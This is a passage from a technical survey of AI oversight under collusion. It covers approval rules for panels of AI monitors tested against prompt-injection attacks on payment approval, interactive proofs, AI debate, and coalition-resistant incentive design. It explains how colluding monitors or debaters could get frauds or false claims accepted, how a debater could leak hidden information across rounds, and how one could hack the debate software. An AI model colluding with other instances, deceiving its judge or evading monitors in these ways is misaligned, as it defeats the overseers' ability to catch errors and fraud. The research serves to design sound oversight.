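The same argument works whenever two listed groups together include every monitor. If no two groups do, the kernel rule is both safe and live. If an action is bad, all the approvers belong to one listed group, so they cannot form a kernel. If an action is good, every monitor outside the faulty group approves, and these monitors form a kernel because no other listed group contains them all. So for factual checks, a rule that is both safe and live exists exactly when the cover number is greater than 2.

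Other kinds of check have different requirements:

| Kind of check | Example | Cover number | If any *f* of *n* monitors may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct verdict comes with proof | A monitor produces a signed order that names a different payee | More than 1 | *n* > *f* |
| Factual | The payee and amount match the order | More than 2 | *n* > 2*f* |
| A matter of judgement, or the agent can show monitors different versions | The tone of an e-mail is appropriate | More than 3 | *n* > 3*f* |

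The limit in the last row is the same as in the generals' problem, where a traitor can tell each listener something different. A payment system can avoid that difficulty by forwarding the same copy of the proposed payment to every monitor.

### One bad family and one bad source

A small grid shows what the list adds to a count. Nine monitors combine three model families with three sources of evidence, so each family has one monitor on each source. The designer wants to survive the failure of any one family together with any one source. If family A fails and someone forges the invoice, these monitors give wrong verdicts:

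| | Invoice | Vendor record | Vendor's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Family B | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Family C | Wrong | Right | Right |

Of the nine monitors, three belong to the family and three read the source. One is in both groups, so five are wrong, and a majority vote approves the fraud. Requiring six approvals would stop this fraud, but if the same five monitors wrongly rejected a correct payment, it would get only four approvals and be blocked.

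Giving some monitors more weight does not help either. There are nine combinations of a family and a source, and each monitor is in the failing group for five of them. The failing group therefore holds five ninths of the total weight on average, and at least that much for at least one combination. A safe rule must require more weight than this group has, but the other monitors hold at most four ninths, which is too little to get a good payment through.

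The kernel rule works because it depends on which monitors approve. When one family and one source fail, the four remaining monitors come from two families and read two sources. No failure of a single family and a single source could affect all four, so they form a kernel and a correct payment goes through. The five wrong monitors all belong to the failed family or read the failed source, so their approval is not enough. Three monitors can be enough, even though these five are not, if they come from three different families and read three different sources.

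The guarantee covers only the listed failures. If two families fail, or if an attacker forges two sources, the monitors that are wrong can form a kernel and approve a fraud. The advantage over voting also depends on the size of the grid. With four families and four sources, one bad family and one bad source make up seven of the 16 monitors, so an ordinary majority vote is safe and live.

### A test on payment approval

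Zanolini tested whether real monitors fail in this pattern. Each of the twelve monitors paired one of four small open-weight models (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) with one of three sources, which were an invoice e-mail, the vendor's record in the firm's accounting system and the vendor's website. Every monitor also saw the request, the proposed payment and the agent's written justification for it. Each attack came through either one source or the justification, and was designed to get either a fraudulent payment approved or a correct one blocked.

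A pilot study ran each attack on 20 invented payments and recorded the group of monitors it fooled at least half the time. When all these groups were put in a single list, the cover number was 2, so no rule could be both safe and live. But the groups differed by type of attack. Attacks that got frauds approved came through a source and fooled only the monitors that read it. Those that got correct payments blocked could come through the justification, which all twelve monitors read, and they fooled eight to ten monitors across families and sources.

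Using a single list was therefore too pessimistic, since it assumed that an attacker who could get a monitor to block payments could also get it to approve fraud. Zanolini instead listed separately the groups of monitors that an attacker could make approve fraud and the groups it could make block correct payments. A safe and live rule exists exactly when no group from the first list combines with a group from the second to include every monitor. For example, an attacker might be able to make any one of four monitors approve a fraud and any two block a correct payment. A rule that requires two approvals is then safe and live, even though two groups from the second list can together include all four monitors.

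If frauds enter only through one source at a time, the kernel rule becomes very simple: pay when the approving monitors have read at least two sources. Zanolini tested this rule in a second study with new payments and new attacks, and pre-registered it, which means fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for success before collecting the data. The approval list again consisted of exactly the three groups of monitors that shared a source. These are the results on attacks that had played no part in setting up the rules:

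| Rule | Correct payments blocked | Frauds approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Best weighted vote | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| Kernel rule for one bad family plus one bad source | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| At least five of twelve approve | 33.2% | 0.1% |
| Majority | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| All twelve approve | 99.3% | 0.0% |

Many of the payments were under attack, so the blocking rates are much higher than a firm would see on an ordinary day. The two-source rule blocked about an eighth as many correct payments as the best vote did, at the same level of safety. Its lead was smaller in tests with attacks aimed at a model family left out of the training data. In three of four such tests, the lead was below the 5 percentage points that Zanolini had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

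The study also tested which monitors failed together. Monitors that read the same source often did, but belonging to the same family predicted almost nothing. How often two monitors made the same mistakes on ordinary payments did not predict joint failure either. Most studies of shared errors report this correlation in normal use, but a designer who chose monitors because theirs was low would have learned little about which ones an attacker could fool at once.

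### The worst case and the rule engine

Zanolini's main worst-case prediction, that no approval group and blocking group would together include all twelve monitors, failed. One attack through the justification made ten monitors block correct payments, and the two that still approved both read the invoice. A forged invoice could make the same two monitors approve a fraud. The firm would see the same two approvals in both cases, so no rule over these twelve monitors could be safe and live against every attack in the study. Zanolini reported this as a negative result, as promised in advance.

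Adding a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine, solved the problem for the attacks in the study. The engine is an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the vendor record. A persuasive note has no effect on it, though a forged record would still defeat it. Under the attack that had left only two invoice readers approving, the engine also approved, so the approvals came from two sources and the payment went through. With the engine included, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

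One rule engine is not enough against an attacker who forges the vendor record and also persuades every model to block, because no monitor is left to approve a correct payment. To withstand *b* forged records while every model fails, a firm needs 2*b* + 1 monitors that no one can persuade, each with its own independent record. For one forged record, that means three rule engines. Zanolini concedes that if all three sources were structured records, those engines could do the whole job without AI. Models become useful when a source is free text, or when someone has to judge whether a payment makes sense.

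Larger models changed the blocking results more than the approval results. Zanolini tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2, though without pre-registration. Frauds again got through only where an attack had reached the monitor's own source. Attacks through the justification made DeepSeek block 45% of the correct payments they targeted but had no effect on the three closed models. With three DeepSeek monitors, even the best rules blocked about a third of correct payments. With Opus and Astra, every rule that required approvals from two sources but not all three made no errors, so counting votes worked as well as counting sources.

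Most of these attacks were written for the small models, and none for Astra or Argon, so the closed models' clean record may not last. Opus rejected 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained a line that looked like a sign of tampering, while the other three rejected none. A two-source rule can tolerate such false rejections as long as only one source makes them.

### How far the result extends to collusion

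The results come from one artificial task with facts that a monitor can check. The three sources were independent by design. In a real firm, the accounting system may copy its bank details from the same e-mail that a forger altered, and the two sources would count as one. The study also assumed that the original request was legitimate, so a payment that matches every record but should never have been requested would pass. For questions of judgement, where correct monitors may disagree, the theory requires a cover number above 3, and Zanolini did not test any such questions.

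The lists are also incomplete, because they contain only the groups that some attack in the study fooled. When Zanolini replayed 18 attacks from the pilot, one made nine monitors block payments, and the second study's list did not include that combination of monitors. The two-source rule still worked because the three remaining monitors read three different sources, but another attack might not leave monitors with such varied sources.

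Collusion is a harder case. The theory can include it, because a designer can put a group of colluding monitors on both lists. But every monitor in the experiment did its job as well as it could with the evidence it had. The finding that frauds stay within one source applies to deceived monitors, and colluding monitors don't need a forged document. Of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve monitors, 48 read different sources, and under the two-source rule any of these pairs could approve a fraud by agreeing to do so.

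Colluding instances of a single model would be enough to defeat the rule, because each family had a monitor on every source. If the three Llama monitors colluded, their approvals would come from three sources and the rule would accept them. The kernel rule for one bad family plus one bad source would refuse them because all three belong to one family, even if someone had also forged a source. In the experiment, this wider protection raised the share of correct payments blocked from 0.9% to 20.6%. The kernel rule would still fail if the instances of two families colluded.

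## Checking AI systems against each other: proofs and debate

Approval rules fail once more monitors collude than the designer allowed for. Another kind of guarantee assumes from the start that the AI systems are untrustworthy and has a weak but trusted party check their arguments. In computer science, the prover is the powerful party that argues for a claim, and the verifier is the party that checks it. The verifier may be a person, a weaker model or an ordinary program. Checking the claim should take it far less effort than working out the answer itself.

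Collusion affects these methods very differently. Some use a single prover, others use two provers that cannot communicate, and AI debate uses two provers with opposed interests that try to expose each other's errors.

### Proofs with one prover

Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The friend can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. After 20 rounds, a liar has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right every time.

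This is an interactive proof. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, define such proofs by two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover convinces the verifier with a probability above a fixed limit, whatever its strategy and however much computing power it has.

In the example, the limit is one half for a single round, and repetition makes it as small as the verifier likes.

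Collusion among provers cannot weaken this guarantee. If a thousand instances of a model work out the friend's answers together, they are still choosing a strategy for one prover, and soundness holds against every such strategy. The guarantee would fail if the colluders included the verifier or could find out how her coin landed.

A computation is polynomial-time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. A polynomial-time verifier can question a single prover to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it would take exponentially long. One such problem is finding the best move in a board game with a limited number of turns. This theorem, which Shamir published in 1992, is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs and PSPACE is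 the class solvable in polynomial memory. The equality also means that a single prover can establish nothing beyond PSPACE.

### Two provers that cannot talk

In a multi-prover proof, as *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines it, the provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions start. This prevents them from adjusting their answers to each other's, as when police question suspects in separate rooms. Two such provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time. This result is known as MIP = NEXP. NEXP contains PSPACE and, most researchers believe, much more.

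A small game shows what isolation adds. Two provers claim that it is possible to colour each corner of a triangle red or blue so that no two corners match. The claim is false, because three corners cannot all have different colours if there are only two colours. The verifier asks each prover for the colour of one corner, and neither learns what the other was asked:

- Half the time, the verifier asks both about the same corner, chosen at random, and accepts if their answers match.
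- The rest of the time, it asks them about two different corners, again chosen at random, and accepts if their answers differ.

Both tests are necessary. If the verifier only asked about different corners, one prover could always say "red" and the other always "blue".

Before the questions start, the liars can agree on a colour for each corner. If they use the same list of colours, they always pass the same-corner test. But the list has to give some pair of corners the same colour, and they fail when the verifier picks that pair, which happens with probability at least 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If their lists differ at some corner, they fail when the verifier asks both of them about it, again with probability at least 1/6. Choosing answers at random does not help, because it only mixes strategies, each of which fails with probability at least 1/6.

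The liars therefore pass one round with probability at most 5/6, and 25 rounds with probability at most (5/6)^25, or about 1%.

If the first prover can tell the second which corner it was asked about, they can pass every round. The first always answers "red", and the second answers "red" if it was asked about the same corner and "blue" if not. Running 25,000 rounds instead of 25 would not catch them.

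Using two instances of one model as the provers does not weaken the guarantee in the same way. Identical weights make it easy for them to give matching answers, but the definition already allows provers to agree on every answer in advance, so the limit of 5/6 still applies. Correlated errors, which make a panel of monitors much less reliable, do not affect this limit. The guarantee fails only if information about one prover's question reaches the other.

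Provers that can talk freely let a verifier check no more than a single prover would. Suppose a protocol stayed sound even when its two provers shared every question and answer. A single prover could then play both parts. An honest one would convince the verifier just as the pair does, and a dishonest one could do nothing that a talking pair could not. The protocol would therefore amount to a single-prover proof and could not go beyond PSPACE. A protocol designed for isolated provers can do much worse than a single-prover proof when they talk, as the triangle game shows.

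A verifier cannot test from inside the protocol whether two provers are isolated. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, which presents a two-prover method for checking that a logical formula has no solution without reading a proof that may be exponentially long. They therefore consider such protocols suitable for safety but not for security. The protocols can catch a faulty program, but an attacker might connect the provers. For AI agents, isolation would also have to exclude covert channels.

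### Debate

Debate does not require isolation. Both AI systems can read everything the other writes, but they must not want the same outcome.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two debaters each answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

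For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a million. Alice has to say how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it.

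Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. Single-prover proofs cover the same class, but debate also works when the answer depends on human judgement, which has no exact mathematical description.

The theorem assumes perfect debaters. With real ones, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question. They ran one small test, in which a judge program saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. One debater was always honest, so the test did not cover cases where neither is.

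The original theory also allowed debaters unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed a version in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out the whole computation, including the steps that call for human judgement. The other, Bob, may object to any step. If he does, the verifier consults people about that step alone and decides who is right. If he never objects, the verifier accepts Alice's result.

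Under certain assumptions, this method can check any polynomial-time computation with a fixed number of human judgements. A thousand-page contract would need no more of them than a ten-page one. The guarantee has two parts, with a constant *c* above one half and a constant *s* below it:

- If the claim is true, an honest Alice convinces the verifier with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
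- If the claim is false, an honest Bob keeps the probability that the verifier accepts it to at most *s*, whatever Alice does.

Each part allows one debater to do anything while the other is honest. Neither part covers two dishonest debaters.

### Debate when nobody can find the flaw

Writing out every step takes a lot of work. It would take less work for Alice to split her claim into smaller ones and for Bob to choose which to examine, as in the prime-counting debate. But a dishonest Alice can then hide a flaw where neither of them can find it.

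Suppose Bob's opponent claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that she is wrong. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't identify it without finding a factor, which could take impractically long. He therefore loses the debate even though he knows that her argument is wrong.

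Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a paper first released in 2025, address this by changing Bob's task:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true. The more probable he considers her answer, the more points she can expect.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
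3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach a question that human judgement can settle.

Alice earns points when she finds errors in Bob's probabilities, and Bob loses the same number. If one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can rate each as 99% likely to be true. Alice cannot exploit the small error in his estimates because she cannot find the false subclaim either.

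The theorem shows that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average score to about the full score, which depends on the rules of the debate, multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right on 70% of questions, she would earn at most about 70% of the full score. Bob needs more computation than Alice to do this, but not vastly more.

An honest Alice can earn the full score if she can answer all the subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have only a limited effect on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support the drug is fairly stable, because a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If a correct argument is unstable, Alice loses, so the method may reject some true claims. An earlier version defined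 stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, but the 2026 version corrects the error.

### What the judge sees when both sides collude

If Bob accepts Alice's figure of 78,500 primes, the judge sees an unchallenged answer, just as she would if the figure were correct. The colluders can also stage a disagreement. Alice gives the right count for the lower half of the range and puts the whole error in the upper half, and Bob disputes the lower half. Twenty rounds later, the judge tests a number that Alice was right about and declares her the winner.

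The effect is easy to state for a debate of two statements. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be 1 if the judge accepts claim *q* after hearing Alice's statement *x* and Bob's reply *y*. Against an opponent, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply:

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

If Bob is on her side, one convenient reply is enough:

there is an *x* and there is a *y* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

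If the two debaters collude, they act as a single prover that writes both sides of the transcript. The judge's procedure offers little protection against such a prover because it relies on Bob, one of the debaters, to find errors.

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice and Bob can get any claim accepted with certainty if they collude, because the verifier adopts Alice's result without consulting anyone when Bob never objects. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe the same arrangement for a trained system in use, where people no longer give feedback and the system accepts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

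Collusion also spoils the protocol's random numbers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) explains that each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and keeps the part after the decimal point. The result is fair if either debater chooses at random, but two colluders can produce any number they want.

Prover-estimator debate has a similar weakness. Bob can say he is certain that Alice's false answer is correct, and Alice can accept all his later estimates as about right. She then gets the full score, just as an honest Alice with a stable argument would. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that developers can tell from Alice's average score whether training has succeeded, but that score would also be perfect if the debaters colluded. Bob's only reason not to collude is that he would lose points.

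Experiments with one-sided arguments give some idea of how judges would respond to colluding debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), most judges who heard only an advocate for an answer erred mainly by accepting wrong answers, but one weak judge, a Qwen model, was about as likely to reject right answers as to accept wrong ones. These judges knew that they were hearing one side, whereas a judge watching colluding debaters would believe that an opponent had already looked for flaws.

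### Whether opposed rewards prevent collusion

The usual reply is that Bob has no motive to collude with Alice in a zero-sum game. Their scores always add up to zero, so any arrangement that raises Alice's score lowers Bob's by the same amount. Two agents may both gain by cheating together if a firm rewards them separately.

Repeated debates do not change this. Suppose the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1, and the debaters agree to take turns losing. Each averages 0, which is what two evenly matched debaters would get without an agreement. Each could do better by breaking the agreement when its turn to lose came. Irving and colleagues point out more generally that agents in a repeated zero-sum game gain nothing by linking one game to the next.

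This reply is sound as long as the rewards are zero-sum and the debaters care about nothing else. Some reasonable-looking changes to the rewards would break the first condition. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warned that they could then collude by telling lies that fit together. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a 2020 post, argues more broadly that seemingly helpful changes may undermine debate by giving the debaters a common interest.

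A penalty for confusing the judge can lead a debater to let a false claim stand, even if the debaters have agreed on nothing. Suppose a win earns 1 point, a loss earns −1, and both debaters get −2 if the debate ends without a clear result. Bob has found a real flaw in Alice's claim, but it is so complicated that he has only a 30% chance of explaining it, and will otherwise leave the judge undecided. If he tries, he can expect 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−2) = −1.1 points. If he keeps quiet and loses, he gets −1, which is slightly better.

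The rewards in real training are often only approximately zero-sum. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a judge model votes eight times on each debate, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes. These shares always add up to 1, so one side's gain is the other's loss. But the experimenters also deduct points for critiques and rebuttals that exceed a word limit, so both debaters can gain from a shorter argument. This shared interest is probably harmless, but developers would need to check that such additions to the reward never let debaters earn more by staying silent than by arguing.

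A checker can drift into approving everything if its reward is not at all opposed to the worker's. *PROVE* (2026) describes a game, not a debate, in which agents learn from feedback about whether they were right to accept a piece of work. If the feedback favours acceptance with probability *p*, accepting earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*). Accepting without evidence therefore earns more whenever *p* is above one half. At 80%, accepting earns 8 points on average and rejecting earns 2. A debater in Bob's position avoids this only because he gains when Alice loses.

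### Debaters with shared weights or outside stakes

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both debaters so that they are equally strong. Two instances of one model might side with each other, but shared weights don't make this inevitable. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, learned by playing against itself, with each side trying to win. But unlike a Go program, an AI agent may have goals beyond the game it is playing.

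A simple calculation shows how shared weights and outside interests could combine. Suppose Bob gets 1 point if he exposes Alice's false claim and −1 if he stays silent, and Alice gets the opposite. Silence costs Bob 2 points and gives Alice 2. Let *w* be how much Bob values one of Alice's points compared with one of his own, and let *s* be the benefit to him, outside the game, of having the claim accepted. Silence is better for him when:

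*s* > 2(1 − *w*)

If Bob cares only about his own score, *w* is 0 and collusion is worthwhile only if the outside benefit exceeds 2 points. If he values Alice's points at 90% of his own, a benefit of 0.2 is enough. If he values her points as much as his own, any outside benefit is enough. A zero-sum reward therefore protects against debaters that maximize their own points, but not against two instances that both aim to get a particular payment approved.

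Training might still prevent this. Bob receives less reward for staying silent than for objecting, so training should reinforce objections whatever his initial goals. But he must sometimes object during training, because training cannot reinforce behaviour that never occurs, and the judge must reward valid objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

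Successful training could also weaken Bob's ability to point out lies. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to point out lies because there are none to practise on, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They also consider an Alice that hacks the software running the debate so that both sides win forever. Bob could win by reporting her, but once the hack succeeds he wins without doing so.

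Even a debater that plays to win has some freedom to pursue other aims. Holland and colleagues studied this in a mathematical model of doubly-efficient debate. The verifier tolerates small errors in the probability estimates of one debater, Alice, so she can shift them slightly in one direction without losing. Each estimate then leaks a little information unrelated to the question, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The verdicts remain correct, so rewards based on them don't discourage the leak. Holland and colleagues reduce it by checking for errors that persist over many rounds, which gives the verifier more work.

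Recent research on cooperative debate studies cooperation that the overseer wants. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), some competing debaters invented evidence or sounded more confident than they should have. The researchers designed an alternative in which both debaters try to reduce uncertainty about the right answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that, for learning, opposed debaters can do worse than cooperating ones, and that verifier errors can do disproportionate damage.

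Neither work tests debaters that secretly cooperate against the judge. The findings may help developers whose debaters share the judge's aims. But if the debaters don't share those aims, making them partners instead of rivals would remove the protection that zero-sum rewards provide.

### Doing without the second prover

Single-prover proofs would avoid the collusion problem, since their guarantee covers any coalition of provers. But the classical versions of these proofs need an exact mathematical description of the computation, and many tasks for AI depend on things that have no such description, such as a person's judgement or the contents of the web. Theorists call such a source an oracle, a black box that both sides can consult but neither can look inside. IP = PSPACE does not hold for every oracle, but the matching theorem for debate does.

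According to Chen and colleagues, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover proof can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. For example, suppose reviewers answer a yes-or-no question about each of a million documents, and the result is whether the number of yeses is odd or even. One false answer reverses the result. A verifier that checks 1,000 answers at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the false one, so it has to check almost all of them to be confident of finding it. In a debate, an honest Bob would point to the false answer, and the verifier would check only that one.

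Chen and colleagues therefore limit themselves to two kinds of computation in which a lie cannot stay so small. One kind is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the result is instead the majority view, and 60% of the million answers are yes. To reverse it, a prover must falsify at least 100,000 answers, or 10% of the total. The chance that 44 random checks miss all of them is at most 0.9^44, or about 1%, and the same number of checks would be enough for a billion documents.

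The prover must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could answer truthfully only on those questions. Chen and colleagues enforce this with checksums or, in a faster version, with a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, which is secure only against provers with limited computing power. The prover must also show that the result follows from the answers it committed to. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the checksum method works through them in layers.

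In the other kind of computation, the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, the type of curve that Shamir's method uses to split a secret. Two different curves of degree 3 meet at most three times, so if the verifier picks one of 101 possible points at random, a false curve matches the true one there with a probability of at most 3/101, or about 3%. The verifier therefore needs to consult the oracle only once. Any database can be converted into this form, but human judgement does not come with such a structure.

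Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that hinges on a few of their answers means little. That is reasonable for an opinion poll but not for every kind of oversight. A single entry can decide whether a year's ledger contains any fraudulent payment. Asking several people about each payment would correct their occasional mistakes, but it would not make the computation robust, because a prover could change the result by falsifying all the answers about one payment, which are a tiny share of the total.

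These protocols also require more work from the verifier than debate does. Guan and colleagues reduce that work for robust computations by relying on a developer's ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later. In the triangle game, the verifier could ask one prover about a corner, restore the saved state and then ask about a different corner. The prover has no memory of the earlier question, so its answers come from a single fixed list of colours, and any such list fails at least a third of the time. Guan and colleagues prove that this method can convert any proof with several isolated provers into one with a single prover, with no loss of soundness.

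They tested their method on a computation that queried an image classifier 67 million times. The verifier queried it only about 76 times and finished in about an eighth of the time needed to repeat the computation. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation itself.

The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier does not reset. For an agent with tools, that could be a file on another computer. It could also be a second running instance that stores the earlier question and passes it on, which makes collusion a threat again.

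*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) has the oracle sign each answer, which offers a way to cover every computation that uses an oracle, including those that are not robust. In the document example, each reviewer would sign a verdict, and the prover would have to show that it had a valid signature for every verdict it used. The prover could not change even one verdict, and the verifier would not have to ask the reviewers again. The method needs no honest opponent, but the signers must certify only genuine answers and keep their keys secret. If the reviewers are themselves AI agents, they can collude with the prover by signing false verdicts.

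## Incentives that bind one agent but not a group

Oversight can also rely on rewards that make good behaviour the best choice for each agent. Economists call the study of how to set such rewards mechanism design, and the party that sets them the principal. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the theory to AI agents whose goals and abilities are unknown. In one result, the principal bases rewards partly on what agents report about one another. This method can bring about any outcome if the agents hold distinct beliefs about each other and the principal can make rewards as large as it likes without giving anything up.

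Rewards that depend on other agents' reports can give agents a reason to coordinate. In a simple scheme, two monitors each earn a point when their verdicts on an action match. If one monitor is honest, the other does best by being honest too. But if both always answer "safe", they earn the point every time without examining any actions.

### Deviating alone and in pairs

A game from Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) shows how much two players can gain by leaving a Nash equilibrium together, even though neither would gain alone. Each player chooses 0 or 1:

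- If everyone chooses 0, each player gets 1.
- If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0.
- In every other case, everyone gets 0.

Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to 1 alone gets 0 instead of 1. But if any two players switch together, they each get 2. Ten players can form 45 such pairs, and a pair that switches reduces the group's total from 10 to 4. The result is also a Nash equilibrium, because either member of the pair would drop from 2 to 0 by switching back, and an outsider who switched to 1 would still get 0.

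### Equilibria that resist coalitions

Game theorists have proposed several stronger kinds of equilibrium. Robert Aumann introduced the strong equilibrium in 1959, and Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern defined the *k*-resilient equilibrium in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006). Both compare what a coalition's members get now with what they would get if they switched to some other joint plan while everyone else stayed put:

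payoff to member *i* now ≥ payoff to member *i* after the switch

In a strong equilibrium, whenever a coalition deviates together, at least one member does not gain. In a *k*-resilient equilibrium, no member of a coalition of up to *k* players gains from any joint deviation. A 1-resilient equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two agents each earn 1, and a joint deviation would give one of them 5 and leave the other at 1. Their current strategies can still form a strong equilibrium, because only one agent would gain by deviating, but they cannot form a 2-resilient equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues chose the stricter condition because one player may control a coalition by hijacking other computers, making threats or promising to share the proceeds.

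Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston took a more lenient approach in 1987. Their coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only those joint deviations that would last, meaning that no smaller group within the coalition would go on to break the new arrangement. Suppose two agents can each report the other's errors or keep quiet, with these payoffs:

| | B keeps quiet | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet | 3 each | A gets −5, B gets 5 |
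| A reports | A gets 5, B gets −5 | −3 each |

Both agents reporting is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that kept quiet alone would see its payoff drop from −3 to −5. It is not a strong equilibrium, because both would gain by keeping quiet together. But it is coalition-proof, because if they agreed to keep quiet, each could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by reporting the other. The principal is therefore safe only if the agents cannot commit to silence, since two agents that could rely on each other's promises would both keep quiet.

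Every strong equilibrium is also coalition-proof (*The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, 2024). In the pair-deviation game, everyone choosing 0 is neither a strong equilibrium nor coalition-proof, because a pair that switches has no reason to switch back.

Resilience concerns what deviators gain, but deviators who gain nothing may still harm other players. In another of Halpern's examples, each agent at a bargaining table gets 2 if everyone stays. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and those who remain then get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, but a single agent that leaves by mistake, or for reasons nobody foresaw, cuts everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0. An equilibrium is *t*-immune if up to *t* deviators cannot make anyone else worse off, and (*k*, *t*)-robust if it is both *k*-resilient and *t*-immune.

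*Gamu Blue* (2024) explains that *k*-resilience protects against any single coalition of up to *k* players, so it may not cover two separate pairs that deviate at the same time. Players who pool their private information can also break some equilibria that would hold if they kept it to themselves. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) therefore uses a stronger definition that allows coalition members to communicate.

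### When resilience is possible

Every game with finitely many players and options has a Nash equilibrium if players may choose at random. Halpern points out that stronger kinds of equilibrium are not guaranteed to exist.

Suppose three agents divide 300 points by majority vote. Each proposes a division, and if at least two propose the same one, it takes effect. Otherwise nobody gets anything. However the three vote, the two with the lowest expected payoffs can expect at most 200 points between them, so they can do better by agreeing to split all 300 between themselves. Some pair can therefore always gain by colluding, and a principal who wanted to prevent this would have to change the rules.

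Resilient equilibria exist for some useful tasks, such as secret sharing. Suppose the agents need every piece to recover the secret, and the principal wants every agent to learn it. A coalition may be tempted to collect the honest agents' pieces while withholding its own, so that only its members learn the secret.

Abraham and colleagues remove the temptation by adding dummy rounds. In each round, a trusted mediator deals new pieces, which encode the real secret with probability *α* and otherwise encode a dummy value. The agents cannot tell which kind they hold until they combine their pieces. If anyone withholds a piece, the honest agents stop for good.

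For example, suppose each agent gets 6 points if everyone learns the secret, 10 if only its own coalition does, and 0 if nobody does. A coalition that withholds a piece gets 10 points per member with probability *α* and nothing otherwise. It gains only if 10*α* is greater than 6, so any *α* up to 0.6 is safe. With *α* at 0.5, withholding earns each member an average of 5 points instead of 6, and the process takes two rounds on average. The scheme works against any coalition that leaves out at least one agent. Secure multi-party computation can replace the mediator, with a small allowance for the chance that someone breaks the encryption.

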